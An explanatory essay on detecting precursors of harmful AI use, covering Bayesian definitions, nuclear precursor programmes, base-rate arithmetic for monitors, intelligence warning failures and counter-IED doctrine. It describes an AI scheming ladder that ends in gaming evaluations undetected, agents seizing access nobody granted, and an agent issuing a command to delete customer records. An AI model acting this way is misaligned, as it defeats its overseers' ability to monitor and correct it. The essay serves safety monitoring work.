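# Detecting the Precursors of Dangerous AI Use Before Harm Occurs

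## What a precursor is and how it differs from early harm

A precursor of dangerous AI use is a sign, before any harm occurs, that a person using AI, or an AI system acting on its own, is heading towards harm. In June 2025, for instance, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged a ChatGPT account and the company banned it. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later wrote to the Canadian government that staff did not tell the police because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met their threshold. About eight months after the account was flagged, its owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to police allegations reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

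The signs include a new account, a tool under construction, an order for materials, and an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks through software instead of only answering questions) trying to open files outside its task. Some point to misuse, meaning a person's use of an AI system to cause harm. Others point to misaligned action, a harmful or unauthorised act by an AI system that its operator did not intend. The alternative to looking for these signs is to wait until harm has begun, then detect it quickly and limit it. Bomb squads, epidemiologists and sellers of synthetic DNA have faced the same choice and have longer records of dealing with it than AI companies do.

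The banned account looks like an obvious warning once the outcome is known. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), a study of how industries learn from near-disasters, suggests it as one reason precursor programmes look easier to run than they are. A usable definition of a precursor has to work for someone who does not yet know the outcome.

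### A definition in terms of probability

Call the harm H and the earlier event X. Then X is a precursor of H if someone could observe it before H, and if H is more likely given X than it was otherwise:

P(H | X) > P(H)

The left side is the probability of harm among the cases where X happened, and the right side is the probability of harm among all cases. X does not have to cause H. For example, a storm is more likely after a barometer falls, though the barometer has no effect on the weather.

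Bayes' rule turns the inequality into a form that is easier to use:

P(H | X) / P(H) = P(X | H) / P(X)

So an event is a precursor exactly when it turns up more often ahead of harm than it does in general. Histories of past attacks supply only the top half of the right-hand fraction. They list what the attacker did beforehand, and it is tempting to read the list as a set of warning signs, but it holds no information about how many harmless people did the same things. (Most attackers also ate breakfast.)

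Engineers often work with a stricter idea. The National Academy of Engineering workshop behind the 2004 volume treated a precursor as an event that must occur for the accident to occur in a given scenario. If X must occur, then P(X | H) is 1 and the ratio above becomes 1 / P(X), which depends entirely on how common X is. Everyone who misuses a chatbot on a company's servers must first send it a message, but all of the chatbot's users do that, so the ratio is 1 and sending a message is not a precursor. If every attacker had to do something that only one user in a hundred does, the ratio would be 100. Necessity alone is therefore a poor guide to what is worth watching, and many good signs are not necessary for harm to occur.

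The inequality is very easy to satisfy, though. A sign that raises the chance of an attack from one in ten million to two in ten million satisfies it, but nobody could sensibly act on so small a chance. Anyone using the definition also needs a probability threshold and a way to estimate the probability.

### How nuclear regulators put a number on it

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been doing this since the summer of 1979, when it set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant, according to a chapter of the National Academy of Engineering volume. A review committee had asked the year before for more analysis of problems at working reactors. The harm H in this programme is damage to the reactor core.

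The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out two calculations. The first is for a plant that ran for some time with broken or missing safety equipment while nothing else went wrong. Analysts compute how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over the period it lasted, and an increase of one in a million or more makes it a precursor. The second is for an actual disturbance, such as an emergency shutdown or a loss of power from the grid. Analysts compute the probability of core damage given that the disturbance happened, which is P(H | X). The threshold is again one in a million, unless the plant's probability of core damage given an unrecoverable loss of feedwater (the supply that keeps the steam system full) or of the condenser that carries heat away is higher, in which case that probability becomes the threshold.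 This exception keeps routine shutdowns from counting as precursors.

A probability threshold can also exclude some alarming events. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant failed and burned for 41 minutes, the reactor shut down, and one of the plant's safety-related electrical circuits lost grid power. Analysts put the probability of core damage at six in a million. The threshold for a precursor at Waterford is 18 in a million, so the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) does not classify the event as a precursor.

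Further up the scale, a precursor is "important" at one in ten thousand and "significant" at one in a thousand, and the commission reports significant precursors to Congress. The highest figure on the list of significant precursors is 0.4, for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry that an engineer started while using a candle to check for air leaks. The most recent entry, as of July 2024, is the damaged reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse in 2002, at 0.006. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is not on the list because the core was damaged, so the event was no longer a precursor to core damage. The list does include an earlier fault at the same reactor, from April 1978.

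Analysts calculate these numbers using a computer model of the particular plant. The model contains event trees, which work forward from a disturbance to show what happens as each safety system succeeds or fails, and fault trees, which work backward from a system's failure to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that would cause it. Analysts mark everything that failed in the real event as failed in the model, check whether the crew could have restored it, and run the model again.

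All of this depends on three conditions that hold for reactors but not for AI use. The reactor's design is known and does not change. Pumps and valves of a given type have failed often enough for engineers to know their failure rates. Federal rules require operators to report events, which gives the programme reports to screen. Of 165 reports in 2024, reviewers discarded 141 at the first pass, analysed the other 24, and found nine precursors. An inspection added a tenth. Even then, the count alone is not very informative, because two of the 74 precursors found between 2015 and 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

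Nobody has a comparable fault tree for how a person with a chatbot becomes an attacker, let alone failure rates for its branches. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent, and the fault-tree work it cites used language models to infer candidate causes from incident reports. That method may reconstruct a tree's structure after an incident, but it doesn't supply the probabilities. Even with better data, attackers would still differ from valves because they can learn what inspectors are looking for.

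So for AI, P(H | X) is nearly always a judgement, and at best a ranking of some signs above others. The National Academy of Engineering committee warned that for new or immature technologies, it may be impossible to define precisely what to report. It added that if the threshold is too high, dangerous events that nobody anticipated go unreported, and if it is too low, false alarms swamp the system and people stop believing it is worth having. As a partial remedy, the committee proposed leaving a way to report severe surprises even where the definitions are strict. This seems more important for AI than for reactors, since surprises are more likely with AI.

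### Capability, preparation and early harm

In AI, "early warning" can mean a warning that a model has become able to help cause harm, that a person or agent is preparing to cause harm, or that harm has begun but is still small. These situations require different observers and responses, and treating them as the same thing causes much confusion.

A precursory capability is a simpler skill that a model needs for a more dangerous one. Pistillo and Stix (2024) introduced the term in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, taking the idea from the event trees of nuclear safety. In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault must be able to pick locks, which takes skill with tools, which takes hand-eye coordination. Before any of that, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault. Pistillo and Stix propose arranging a model's skills in the same way, in zones that lead up to a "red line",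 a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

Their worked example is scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the model's operators do not share. In the first zone, a model can reason about itself and achieve goals. In later zones, models can reason about who oversees them, then about the need to undermine that oversight, then achieve goals covertly. In the last, a model can game its evaluations without anyone noticing. Developers would tell government AI safety institutes about each skill when internal tests first revealed it, before release, whereas under the arrangements reviewed in 2024 such information mostly came out at release. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), a summary from the organisation where both authors worked, adds that each skill could also serve as a tripwire that obliges a company to strengthen its safeguards.

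This is a reasonable way to decide when a model needs stronger protection. It does not help anyone find the dangerous user, because a model on a company's servers has much the same capabilities for everyone who logs in. A new capability raises P(H) across the whole population at once. The thief shows the other limitation too. Hand-eye coordination is a "but for" skill for burglary, and nearly everybody has it, so its 1 / P(X) is close to 1. (Pistillo and Stix note themselves that some skills are required for many actions and others unlock something specific.)

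A precursor of use is an event that can be traced to a particular actor. Examples include a thief renting the room next to a bank, an account's requests moving from general chemistry towards one particular toxic product, and an AI agent trying to obtain access that nobody gave it. Such an event singles out one case from many, which makes intervention possible but also creates a risk of acting against the wrong person. The model's capability also matters, since the same request is more worrying when the model could fulfil it. Capability and use are harder to separate in AI agents than in people, because a model that games a safety test demonstrates the capability by using it.

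Outcome detection finds a harm once it has begun or happened, for example by identifying the first victim of a fraud or the first computer that ransomware locks. Its great advantage is that investigators have something definite to find, but by then somebody has already suffered, and for some harms the first instance does most of the damage. Outcome detection is the main alternative to watching for precursors, and an organisation with a limited number of investigators has to decide how many to assign to each.

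Official definitions make roughly the same distinction. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes the OECD, the intergovernmental economic body, as reserving "AI incident" for events that lead to harm and using "AI hazard" for those that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". "Plausibly" is a much less precise threshold than the one in a million used for reactors.

The line between a precursor and early harm depends on the choice of H. The first fraud victim is an outcome if H is "someone loses money" and a precursor if H is "ten thousand people lose money". Both readings are valid, but if the people running a monitoring scheme don't fix H in advance, they can claim to have prevented harm that they only detected early. The same problem arises in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which uses a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5 for loss of control,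 a state in which operators can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what an AI system does. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research, level 2 covers isolated incidents in real deployments, and level 3 covers consistent ones. Level 4 includes measurable harm. That harm may still be a precursor of a much larger loss of control, but a warning at that level comes too late for the people already harmed.

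### The terms for judging a sign

In the same framework, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow two terms from intelligence agencies. An indicator is a sign named in advance as worth watching for, such as an agent gaining access that nobody granted. An indication is evidence that the sign has occurred, such as a log entry showing that an agent gained this access. Naming the sign beforehand gives some protection against hindsight, but it doesn't establish that the sign predicts anything. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven of their indicators have already appeared in experiments, research or deployed systems, but they still describe loss of control as hypothetical, so there are no cases yet from which to estimate P(H | X).

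The remaining terms measure how well a monitor performs. After the first row, every example in the table uses an invented population of 1,000 accounts, 10 of which belong to people preparing harm.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | The time between detecting a sign and the harm it precedes | From the June 2025 ban to the Tumbler Ridge attack: about eight months |
| Base rate | The share of a monitored population that is in fact dangerous | 10 accounts in 1,000: 1% |
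| Sensitivity | The share of dangerous cases that a monitor flags | It flags 8 of the 10: 80% |
| False-positive rate | The share of harmless cases that a monitor flags | It flags 50 of the other 990: about 5% |
| Precision | The share of flagged cases that are in fact dangerous | 8 of the 58 flagged accounts: about 14% |

If X is "the monitor flags this account" and H is "the account is dangerous", then P(H) in the definition is the base rate and P(H | X) is precision. A flag is therefore a precursor whenever precision exceeds the base rate, which happens exactly when sensitivity exceeds the false-positive rate. The invented monitor's precision is 14%, well above the 1% base rate, but six out of seven of the accounts it flags are still harmless. People tend to mistake "80% sensitivity" for the chance that a flagged account is dangerous. That chance is the precision, which is usually far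 lower and falls further as danger becomes rarer.

Useful lead time is what remains after somebody has read the alert, decided what it means and reached a person who can act on it. Eight months of warning is ample, while eight minutes might be enough to cut off a software agent but would be useless for most police work.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot how long a certain poison takes to act. The question is a precursor if poisoners make up a larger share of the people who ask it than of users overall. They probably do, if only because a poisoner has a reason to ask and most people never do. The question would then be a precursor even though the novelist is a false positive, because the term describes the event rather than the person.

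More context can change whether something counts as a precursor. If the account also holds six months of draft chapters with a detective in them, the probability of harm given both the question and the drafts may well be no higher than the base rate. The combination is then not a precursor, even though the question alone is. How far the context clears the user depends on how hard it is to fake. Anyone can type "this is for a novel." Six months of drafts used to be much harder to fake, but a language model can now produce something similar in an afternoon.

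*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which uses an engineering method to trace hazards in AI systems, defines a near miss as an unwanted and unplanned event that causes no loss but could have caused one under different conditions. For example, an agent sends a command that would delete a company's customer records, but a permission setting happens to block it. The chance for that command to cause harm has passed, but the event is a precursor of the next harm because whatever led the agent to send the command remains, and the permission setting may not be in place next time. Most entries on the nuclear list are near misses in this sense.

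Near misses are also far more common than accidents, which makes them easier to learn from. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organisations deploying AI should record them routinely, as aviation and nuclear power do. Near misses mostly reveal the condition of a system, including its controls and weak points, and are much less useful for distinguishing one user from another.

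A failed attempt resembles a near miss in that no harm followed, perhaps because the model refused to help or the device did not work. But a near miss is an accident, whereas in a failed attempt someone meant to cause harm. If no one suffered any loss, the attempt is not early harm in the sense used here, however criminal law treats it. An attack that locks one computer before it stalls is early harm. A failed attempt is among the strongest precursors because it removes most of the doubt about intent that exists in the novelist's case. It also differs from an equipment failure because the danger remains afterwards. Repairing a pump removes the fault, but a refusal or a closed account stops only one attempt, and the person who made it still has the same intention and knows a little more about the safeguards.

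## When acting early costs less than waiting

Acting on a precursor means closing an account, or sending the police to someone's door, before that person has hurt anybody. Some of the people affected would never have hurt anybody. The case for doing it anyway rests on four premises:

1. The harm is too fast or too irreversible to stop once it has begun.
2. It has observable precursors.
3. Those precursors separate danger from ordinary activity well enough.
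4. Someone who sees them can act in time.

Each premise holds better for some harms than for others, and strength in one does not make up for the lack of another. For example, even an excellent monitor cannot prevent harm if nobody reads its alerts in time.

### Harms that leave no time to respond

Many harms can be reversed, or unfold slowly enough to be stopped after they start. A bank that misses one fraudulent payment can often reverse it and block similar ones, and a company with good backups can restore computers that an attacker has locked. For such harms, quick detection and repair may well protect more people for the same money than prediction does.

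That objection does not apply to every harm, though. A gunman can kill many people within minutes, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading. So the objection has to be checked against each harm, by asking how much damage would remain after the best available response. Damage counts in favour of acting early only if early action would prevent it and a later response would not prevent or reverse it. A large fraud that the bank can mostly reverse may give less reason to act early than a small one that it can't.

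### Rare attacks and missing patterns

The best-known criticism of the idea that terrorism has usable precursors is *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), by Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a think tank. They objected to searching large databases for statistical patterns that might reveal future terrorists. Retailers can learn patterns from millions of purchases, and card companies from thousands of frauds a year. Major terrorist attacks happened once every few years and each was planned differently, so there was no common pattern to learn. Investigators could instead flag whatever looks unusual, but everybody is unusual in some respect, and a terrorist can take care to look ordinary.

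Jonas and Harper's main example is a search that Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint, ran just after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He searched the company's records for people with traits he associated with terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. An early pass returned 32,000 people. He eventually produced a list of the 1,200 he thought most threatening, five of whom were hijackers in the attacks. Jonas and Harper call this a failure because more than 99% of the names were wrong, and because Asher already knew who the attackers were and how they had worked.

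Hindsight is a much bigger problem for this list than its low share of hijackers. Five of the 1,200 people on it were hijackers, or one in 240, whereas the 19 hijackers were about one in 16 million of the American population. Interviewing all 1,200 in August 2001 would have been worthwhile for a chance of stopping the attacks, but nobody had such a list then, and a search modelled on the last plot may find no trace of the next one. The search would also have put 1,195 other people under suspicion, partly because of their religion.

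Jonas and Harper preferred to start from known suspects and follow their connections. Two of the September 11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had attended a terrorist planning meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000 while agents watched. They later lived together in San Diego, where al-Hazmi was in the phone book under his own name. When the FBI began to look for al-Mihdhar in late August 2001, it treated the lead as routine and gave one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, 30 days to open a case. Taipale (2007) answered in testimony to the U.S. Senate that counterterrorism does need predictive tools, and that suitable technology and policy could reconcile them with privacy.

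A harm can have precursors even when there are too few cases to show a statistical pattern. If an attack needs a particular material, the attacker has to obtain it, even if only one person has ever tried. Analysts can therefore use what the harm requires to decide what to watch for, without a long history of cases. But they cannot learn from this how often innocent people do the same things, which is the weakest point in the case for early action.

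### One million users, ten of them dangerous

Suppose an AI company has 1,000,000 users, 10 of whom are planning serious harm, and a very good monitor with a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On average, the monitor flags 9.9 of the 10 planners and about 1,000 of the other 999,990 users. Its precision is therefore 9.9 out of roughly 1,010, or about 1%.

The company then runs a second check, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, on the flagged accounts. The check keeps about 8.9 of the 9.9 planners and about 20 of the 1,000 others, which raises precision to about 31%.

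| Whom the company acts against | Planners | Others | Precision | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every user | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% | about 100,000 |
| Users flagged by the first check | 9.9 | about 1,000 | about 1% | about 101 |
| Users flagged by both checks | 8.9 | about 20 | about 31% | about 2.2 |

The last column is the number of false alarms for each planner caught. After the first check there are about 101, so acting early breaks even when catching one planner prevents about 101 times the harm that one false alarm causes. After both checks, that ratio falls to 2.2. Whether 101 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the company does with a flag. Having an employee read 101 conversations is justified if it prevents a serious assault, but 101 police raids on innocent people would not be.

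The second check wrongly clears one planner in ten. The accounts it clears include about one planner and 980 harmless users. If the harm avoided per planner is more than about 990 times the harm done by a false alarm, the company would do better to ignore the second check and act on every account the first one flags.

All of this assumes that the two checks are independent for harmless users, meaning that those flagged by the first check are no more likely than the rest to be flagged by the second. Two classifiers that read the same message will probably both wrongly flag the same crime novelist. If the second check wrongly flags half of the 1,000 harmless users instead of 2%, 500 of them remain alongside the 8.9 planners, and precision is below 2%. If the second check merely repeats the first, precision stays at about 1% while the company's managers believe it is 31%. To learn the true precision,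 they would have to measure the second check's false-positive rate on accounts that the first has already flagged, since the rate for ordinary users could be far lower.

Intelligence analysts face the same problem when several reports trace back to one informant. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) presents a mathematical model of when an analyst should raise an alarm, which treats dependent sources as a single source.

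Computer security researchers faced the base-rate problem long before AI companies did. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false-positive rate, about 58% are real. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even if the detector catches every intrusion. So a designer gains far more by reducing false alarms than by catching the last few intruders.

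Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he borrowed from research on power stations, paper mills and ships. That research suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. He then compared the required false-alarm rate with published tests. Some detectors that looked for traces of known attacks came close to it, although they detected far fewer attacks when testers used unfamiliar ones. Detectors that flagged unusual behaviour had false-alarm rates several orders of magnitude too high. He added that nobody had proved the required rate unreachable. Those detectors are long obsolete, but the arithmetic applies to any monitor that looks for something rare. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that ignoring the alarms also makes a detector useless, and proposes "waiting-time policies"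 as an alternative to acting on each one.

### The rule for acting

The break-even ratios come from a general rule. Let p be the probability that a flagged case is dangerous, which is the monitor's precision if nothing else distinguishes the case. Let C be the cost of acting against an innocent case, and L the extra harm that early action avoids in a dangerous one. Acting gains L with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile when

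pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, and therefore

p > C / (C + L)

If L is 50 times C, for example, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The company in the example above should then act on an account that both checks have flagged (31%) but not on one that only the first has flagged (1%).

The same flag can justify one action and not another, because C depends on the action. *Data Mining for Terrorists* (Schneier, 2006) notes that data mining works where a false positive does little harm, such as prompting a phone call from a card company or an uninteresting advertisement. Jonas and Harper estimate that marketers' searches for new customers are wrong more than 90% of the time. Marketers accept this because each mistake costs about a dollar and wastes a moment of someone's attention.

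When L is high, accuracy is also a poor way to score a forecaster. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts retells a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. The man denied every prediction of war that reached him and reputedly boasted that he had been wrong only twice.

The rule leaves out time. A company that is unsure about an account can often keep watching it, so the choice may be between acting now and acting next week on better evidence. Blum and Paté-Cornell model an analyst who faces this choice in each period. Waiting for another signal might prevent a false alarm, but it uses up some of the lead time that the response needs. For simplicity, they assume that the crisis will come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never truly false. That assumption is reasonable for the Japanese fleet in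 late November 1941, but not for chatbot users, nearly all of whom will never attack anyone.

### Why a catastrophe does not justify every alarm

As L grows, the threshold C / (C + L) falls towards zero. If L is a million times C, the threshold is about one in a million. A user picked at random from the example has a one in 100,000 chance of being a planner, which is ten times the threshold, so by this rule the company should close all million accounts and doesn't need a monitor. The same reasoning can justify almost any alarm if the imagined disaster is bad enough.

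The algebra is correct, so the error must be in its inputs. One mistake is to treat C as fixed. The millionth false alarm does more harm than the first, because investigators are limited and each false lead takes them away from a real one. Jonas and Harper describe a test with 99% accuracy that would flag about three million people if the government applied it to the whole American population. Suppose the invented company's staff can investigate 50 accounts a month. If they pick 50 at random from the 1,010 that the first check flagged, they will find half a planner on average. If they instead investigate the 29 that both checks flagged, they will find about nine and have time left over. When investigators' time is limited, they need to decide which cases deserve it most, and a threshold that nearly every case passes does not help them do that.

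Another mistake is to treat p as known. The example assumed 10 planners, but no real company knows how many there are. With the same two checks, precision after the second would be about 4% if there were one planner and about 82% if there were 100, even though the monitor would be the same and would flag the same 20 harmless people.

The rate of biological attacks, for example, is very uncertain. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. If the period is about 40 years, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from one attack every seven years to one every 1,600 years. Even this interval assumes a constant rate, which people who worry about AI doubt.

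Counting potential attackers does not narrow the range much. Olvera reports two experts' estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes, which range from under a hundred to tens of thousands. The base rate also depends on how many of these people want to attack anyone with a disease. Olvera argues that few would, since bombs and guns are cheaper, quicker to obtain and easier to aim. An estimate of p based on these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. When L is enormous, an error of that size determines whether the rule leads to doing nothing or to acting against thousands of people.

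A formal model still relies on guesswork. It is useful because it makes the guesses explicit, so other people can dispute them. Blum and Paté-Cornell needed 103 assessments to describe Japan's possible intentions when they applied their model to Pearl Harbor. Describing how the fleet might move would have taken about 776 more, so they replaced most of those with a rule of thumb.

### Whether anyone listens

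False alarms also make people trust later warnings less. In May 1973, the Israeli command considered an attack more likely than it later did in October, but none came in May. According to Betts, being wrong in May made David Elazar, the chief of staff, less credible to intelligence officers, so he could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. Even a correct warning can reduce trust. If the attacker learns that surprise is lost and calls off the attack, the prediction looks false and the people who made it look foolish.

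The case for acting early assumes that someone who sees the signs can act in time. The classic study of this problem is *Pearl Harbor* (1962), in which the historian Roberta Wohlstetter examines why the United States was unprepared in 1941 despite so many warnings. She concluded that the true signals were scattered among agencies and buried in "noise", the mass of irrelevant and conflicting information around them. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, a summary of her argument, mentions intelligence that pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines as the target, and earlier false alarms that had made the United States less vigilant.

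Betts was more pessimistic, concluding that intelligence failures are inevitable. He argued that major failures of warning come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and only secondarily from analysts who miss data. He also argued that evidence will always be ambiguous, and that the usual remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate or always planning for the worst case, are either impractical or bring problems along with their benefits.

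Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, thought both accounts were weakened by their focus on disasters. In the Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008), he argues that warnings work when they are precise about what the plotters are doing and reach decision makers who are willing to listen. Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, which he counts as an intelligence success. In a review of the book, Burkett (2017), a historian at the CIA, reports Dahl's view that Wohlstetter was wrong to think specific warnings of Pearl Harbor were lost in the noise, because nobody had collected any.

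Another possibility is that the Americans had useful evidence and misread it. After 26 November 1941, they intercepted no radio signals they could attribute to the Japanese carriers. Some analysts reported this as no sign of movement. But a study in March 1941 had warned that a fast raiding force might reach Hawaii unnoticed, so Blum and Paté-Cornell treat the silence as a signal. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Collecting more information would help if the relevant information was missing, but would add to the noise if it was there and hard to find.

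Dahl's most useful evidence is a collection of 176 unsuccessful terrorist plots against American targets between 1987 and October 2010 (*The Plots that Failed*, 2011). Police, intelligence officers or other outsiders stopped 128 of them. Of those 128, 89 were domestic, and 66 of the domestic plots involved informants, undercover agents or tips from the public. Intercepted communications played a part in only 17 of the 128. Usually somebody close to the plotters told the authorities what they were doing, and few of the successes came from an analyst piecing together faint clues.

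Dahl acknowledges that a collection of failed plots cannot show whether informants were just as common around the plots that succeeded. Burkett objects that when leaders reject a correct warning, Dahl still counts it as an intelligence failure, on the grounds that the warning can't have been clear or specific enough. This makes Dahl's theory hard to refute, because any ignored warning was by definition not good enough. Dahl's defence is that a surprise attack does as much damage whether or not analysts predicted it correctly. Wirtz continues the debate in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (2024), restating the paradox he finds in Betts's work, that major failures will happen even though accurate signals always precede them.

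Two of Dahl's cases show how precise information helps in deciding when to act. In 2001 an anonymous letter told the FBI about a group of men from Lackawanna, New York, who had attended an al-Qaeda training camp. Agents watched the men and arrested them in September 2002, after one sent an ominous email about a "very huge" meal. The men pleaded guilty to supporting terrorism, but investigators found no firm evidence that they intended an attack. In January 2006 a shop worker in New Jersey reported a video of men firing weapons and chanting. The FBI placed two informants in the group and waited to make arrests until May 2007, when two of the men tried to buy machine guns. A jury convicted five of conspiring to kill soldiers at Fort Dix.

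Waiting made the second case much stronger, though defence lawyers in such cases usually argue that the informants led their clients into the crime. The FBI could reasonably wait because its informants had a good chance of hearing about an attack before it happened. Without informants inside the group, the same delay would have risked people's lives.

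## Counter-bomb doctrine: looking for the network before the explosion

American forces in Iraq faced far more attacks than any investigator of terrorist plots at home, so they had far more to learn from. They worried most about the improvised explosive device (IED), a homemade bomb that insurgents usually hid beside or under a road. Rick Atkinson's Washington Post series *Left of Boom* (2007) gave a military count of more than 81,000 IED attacks in Iraq since the first fatal one. About 25,000 came in the first nine months of 2007, or roughly 90 a day.

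"Left of boom" is soldiers' slang for everything before the explosion on a timeline that runs from left to right. Atkinson (2007) reports in *The single most effective weapon against our deployed forces* that Army officers were talking as early as 2003 about breaking up insurgent cells before they could build and place their bombs.

The idea became more attractive over the next two years. In the first half of 2004, bombs killed more than 100 American soldiers, and attacks were approaching 15 a day (Atkinson, *There was a two-year learning curve*, 2007). Heavier armour helped only up to a point. In August 2005, a bomb exploded under a 26-ton armoured personnel carrier and killed 14 Marines (Atkinson, *You can't armor your way out of this problem*, 2007). *Rethinking IED Strategies* (Moulton, 2009), an article by a U.S. Navy commander, accepted that troops had reduced the bombs' physical effects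 but argued that they could not "out-armor or out-engineer the problem".

### Three lines of effort

A roadside bomb needs people to pay for it, obtain the materials, build it and put it in place (soldiers call the last of these the emplacer). Each of them does something that somebody might notice. *Warfighter Support* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), notes that no single American body was responsible for coordinating the work against improvised explosive devices (IEDs) until 2006. That year the Department of Defense set up the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), which sorted its projects into three lines of effort.

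"Attack the network" meant identifying financiers, suppliers, bomb builders and the people who planted the bombs, as well as the links between them. "Defeat the device" meant finding or disabling bombs already in place, and protecting troops from those that went off. "Train the force" meant teaching soldiers to spot warning signs and use their equipment properly.

If H is the explosion, a payment to the bomb's builder and a bomb already under the road are both precursors, but the bomb under the road leaves far less time to act. Looking for earlier precursors gives more time to respond but usually reduces precision. A man digging beside a road at two in the morning is quite likely to be placing a bomb, but a patrol has only minutes to respond. Someone wiring money to a cousin in Baghdad could be paying for next month's bombs, which would leave weeks to investigate, but nearly everyone who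 sends money this way is only supporting a relative.

Arresting a skilled builder may also stop fifty bombs, compared with one for an emplacer. L in the rule for acting early is therefore much larger for the builder, which is the best argument for pursuing him on weaker evidence.

JIEDDO's commander, Lieutenant General Michael Barbero, said in a 2012 interview that anyone worrying about the device is "playing defense". Yet defeating the device still drew the most attention and funding at JIEDDO, according to the summary in *Comparing IEDs and Digital Threats*, a post on the computer security blog TaoSecurity. One likely reason is that a jammer or an armoured vehicle can be tested on a range, but nobody can count the bombs a jailed financier would have paid for.

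### Why falling casualties settle little

American deaths in Iraq fell sharply after the middle of 2007. By then the United States had sent tens of thousands of extra troops, many Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq, and better-armoured vehicles were on their way. Any of these could have reduced deaths even if no financiers had been arrested.

A simple formula shows why the total is so hard to interpret:

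deaths = bombs placed × share not found in time × deaths per explosion

Suppose insurgents place 1,000 bombs, troops find half of them, and the other 500 kill an average of 0.2 soldiers each, for a total of 100 deaths. Deaths would fall to 50 if raids on the network halved the number of bombs, if better-trained troops found 75% of the bombs instead of 50%, or if stronger vehicles halved the deaths per explosion.

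Separate counts of bombs placed, bombs found and deaths per explosion would narrow the possible explanations. Even then, the number of bombs also falls when insurgents agree to a truce or move to the next district. Commanders tend to send specialist teams where bombing is worst, so the districts that get the most help can look the least successful.

JIEDDO could not resolve this because, as GAO found in October 2009, it lacked both a means of gauging the effectiveness of its work and reliable data for doing so. Staff collected some of the data inconsistently. JIEDDO also had no clear criteria for which training it would fund, and had paid for some that may have been mainly for purposes other than defeating IEDs. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2010), a review required by Congress, called for a better internal control system. RAND's *Assessment of Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization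 (JIEDDO) Training Activity* (2013) examined whether the training duplicated what other agencies offered. That could identify waste, but it would not show whether trained soldiers found more bombs.

Attacking the network may well have saved many lives, and the reasoning behind it is sound. But the audits do not measure its effect, so people who cite it as a proven model for AI overstate the evidence.

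### When the network includes the wrong people

Investigators who map a network treat contact with a suspect as evidence, which produces false positives among people who know the suspect for innocent reasons. Suppose a bomb-maker phones 50 people in a month and five of them help him. Being on his call list is a real precursor, but the other 45 are relatives, customers or a landlord. If each of the 50 phones 50 others, the next ring contains up to 2,500 people, and the share involved is probably much lower.

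In a war, suspicion may lead to a night raid, months in detention or an air strike. C, the harm done by acting against an innocent person, is then enormous, and some of it falls on the investigators. If soldiers arrest an innocent person, the family is unlikely to report the next bomb and may start helping the bombers. Network mapping relies on local people who are willing to talk, so these mistakes leave investigators with less evidence.

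### How investigators found plots in the United States

Civilian records give more detail about which signs helped uncover plots. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) used news reports, court records and terrorism databases to identify 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. All were meant to cause casualties or catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. The authorities foiled 68 of them, or 79%. The other 18 were carried out, including some in which the bomb failed.

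That success rate depends heavily on what counts as a plot. Strom and colleagues excluded small attacks on property, including more than 135 by animal rights and environmental groups, none of which had been foiled. Adding 135 to the total would lower the share foiled to about 31%. Excluding them was reasonable, since police give such attacks low priority and the press barely covers them, but it means the 79% describes plots that investigators were trying hard to find. The figure also leaves out plots foiled in secret and plots that fizzled out.

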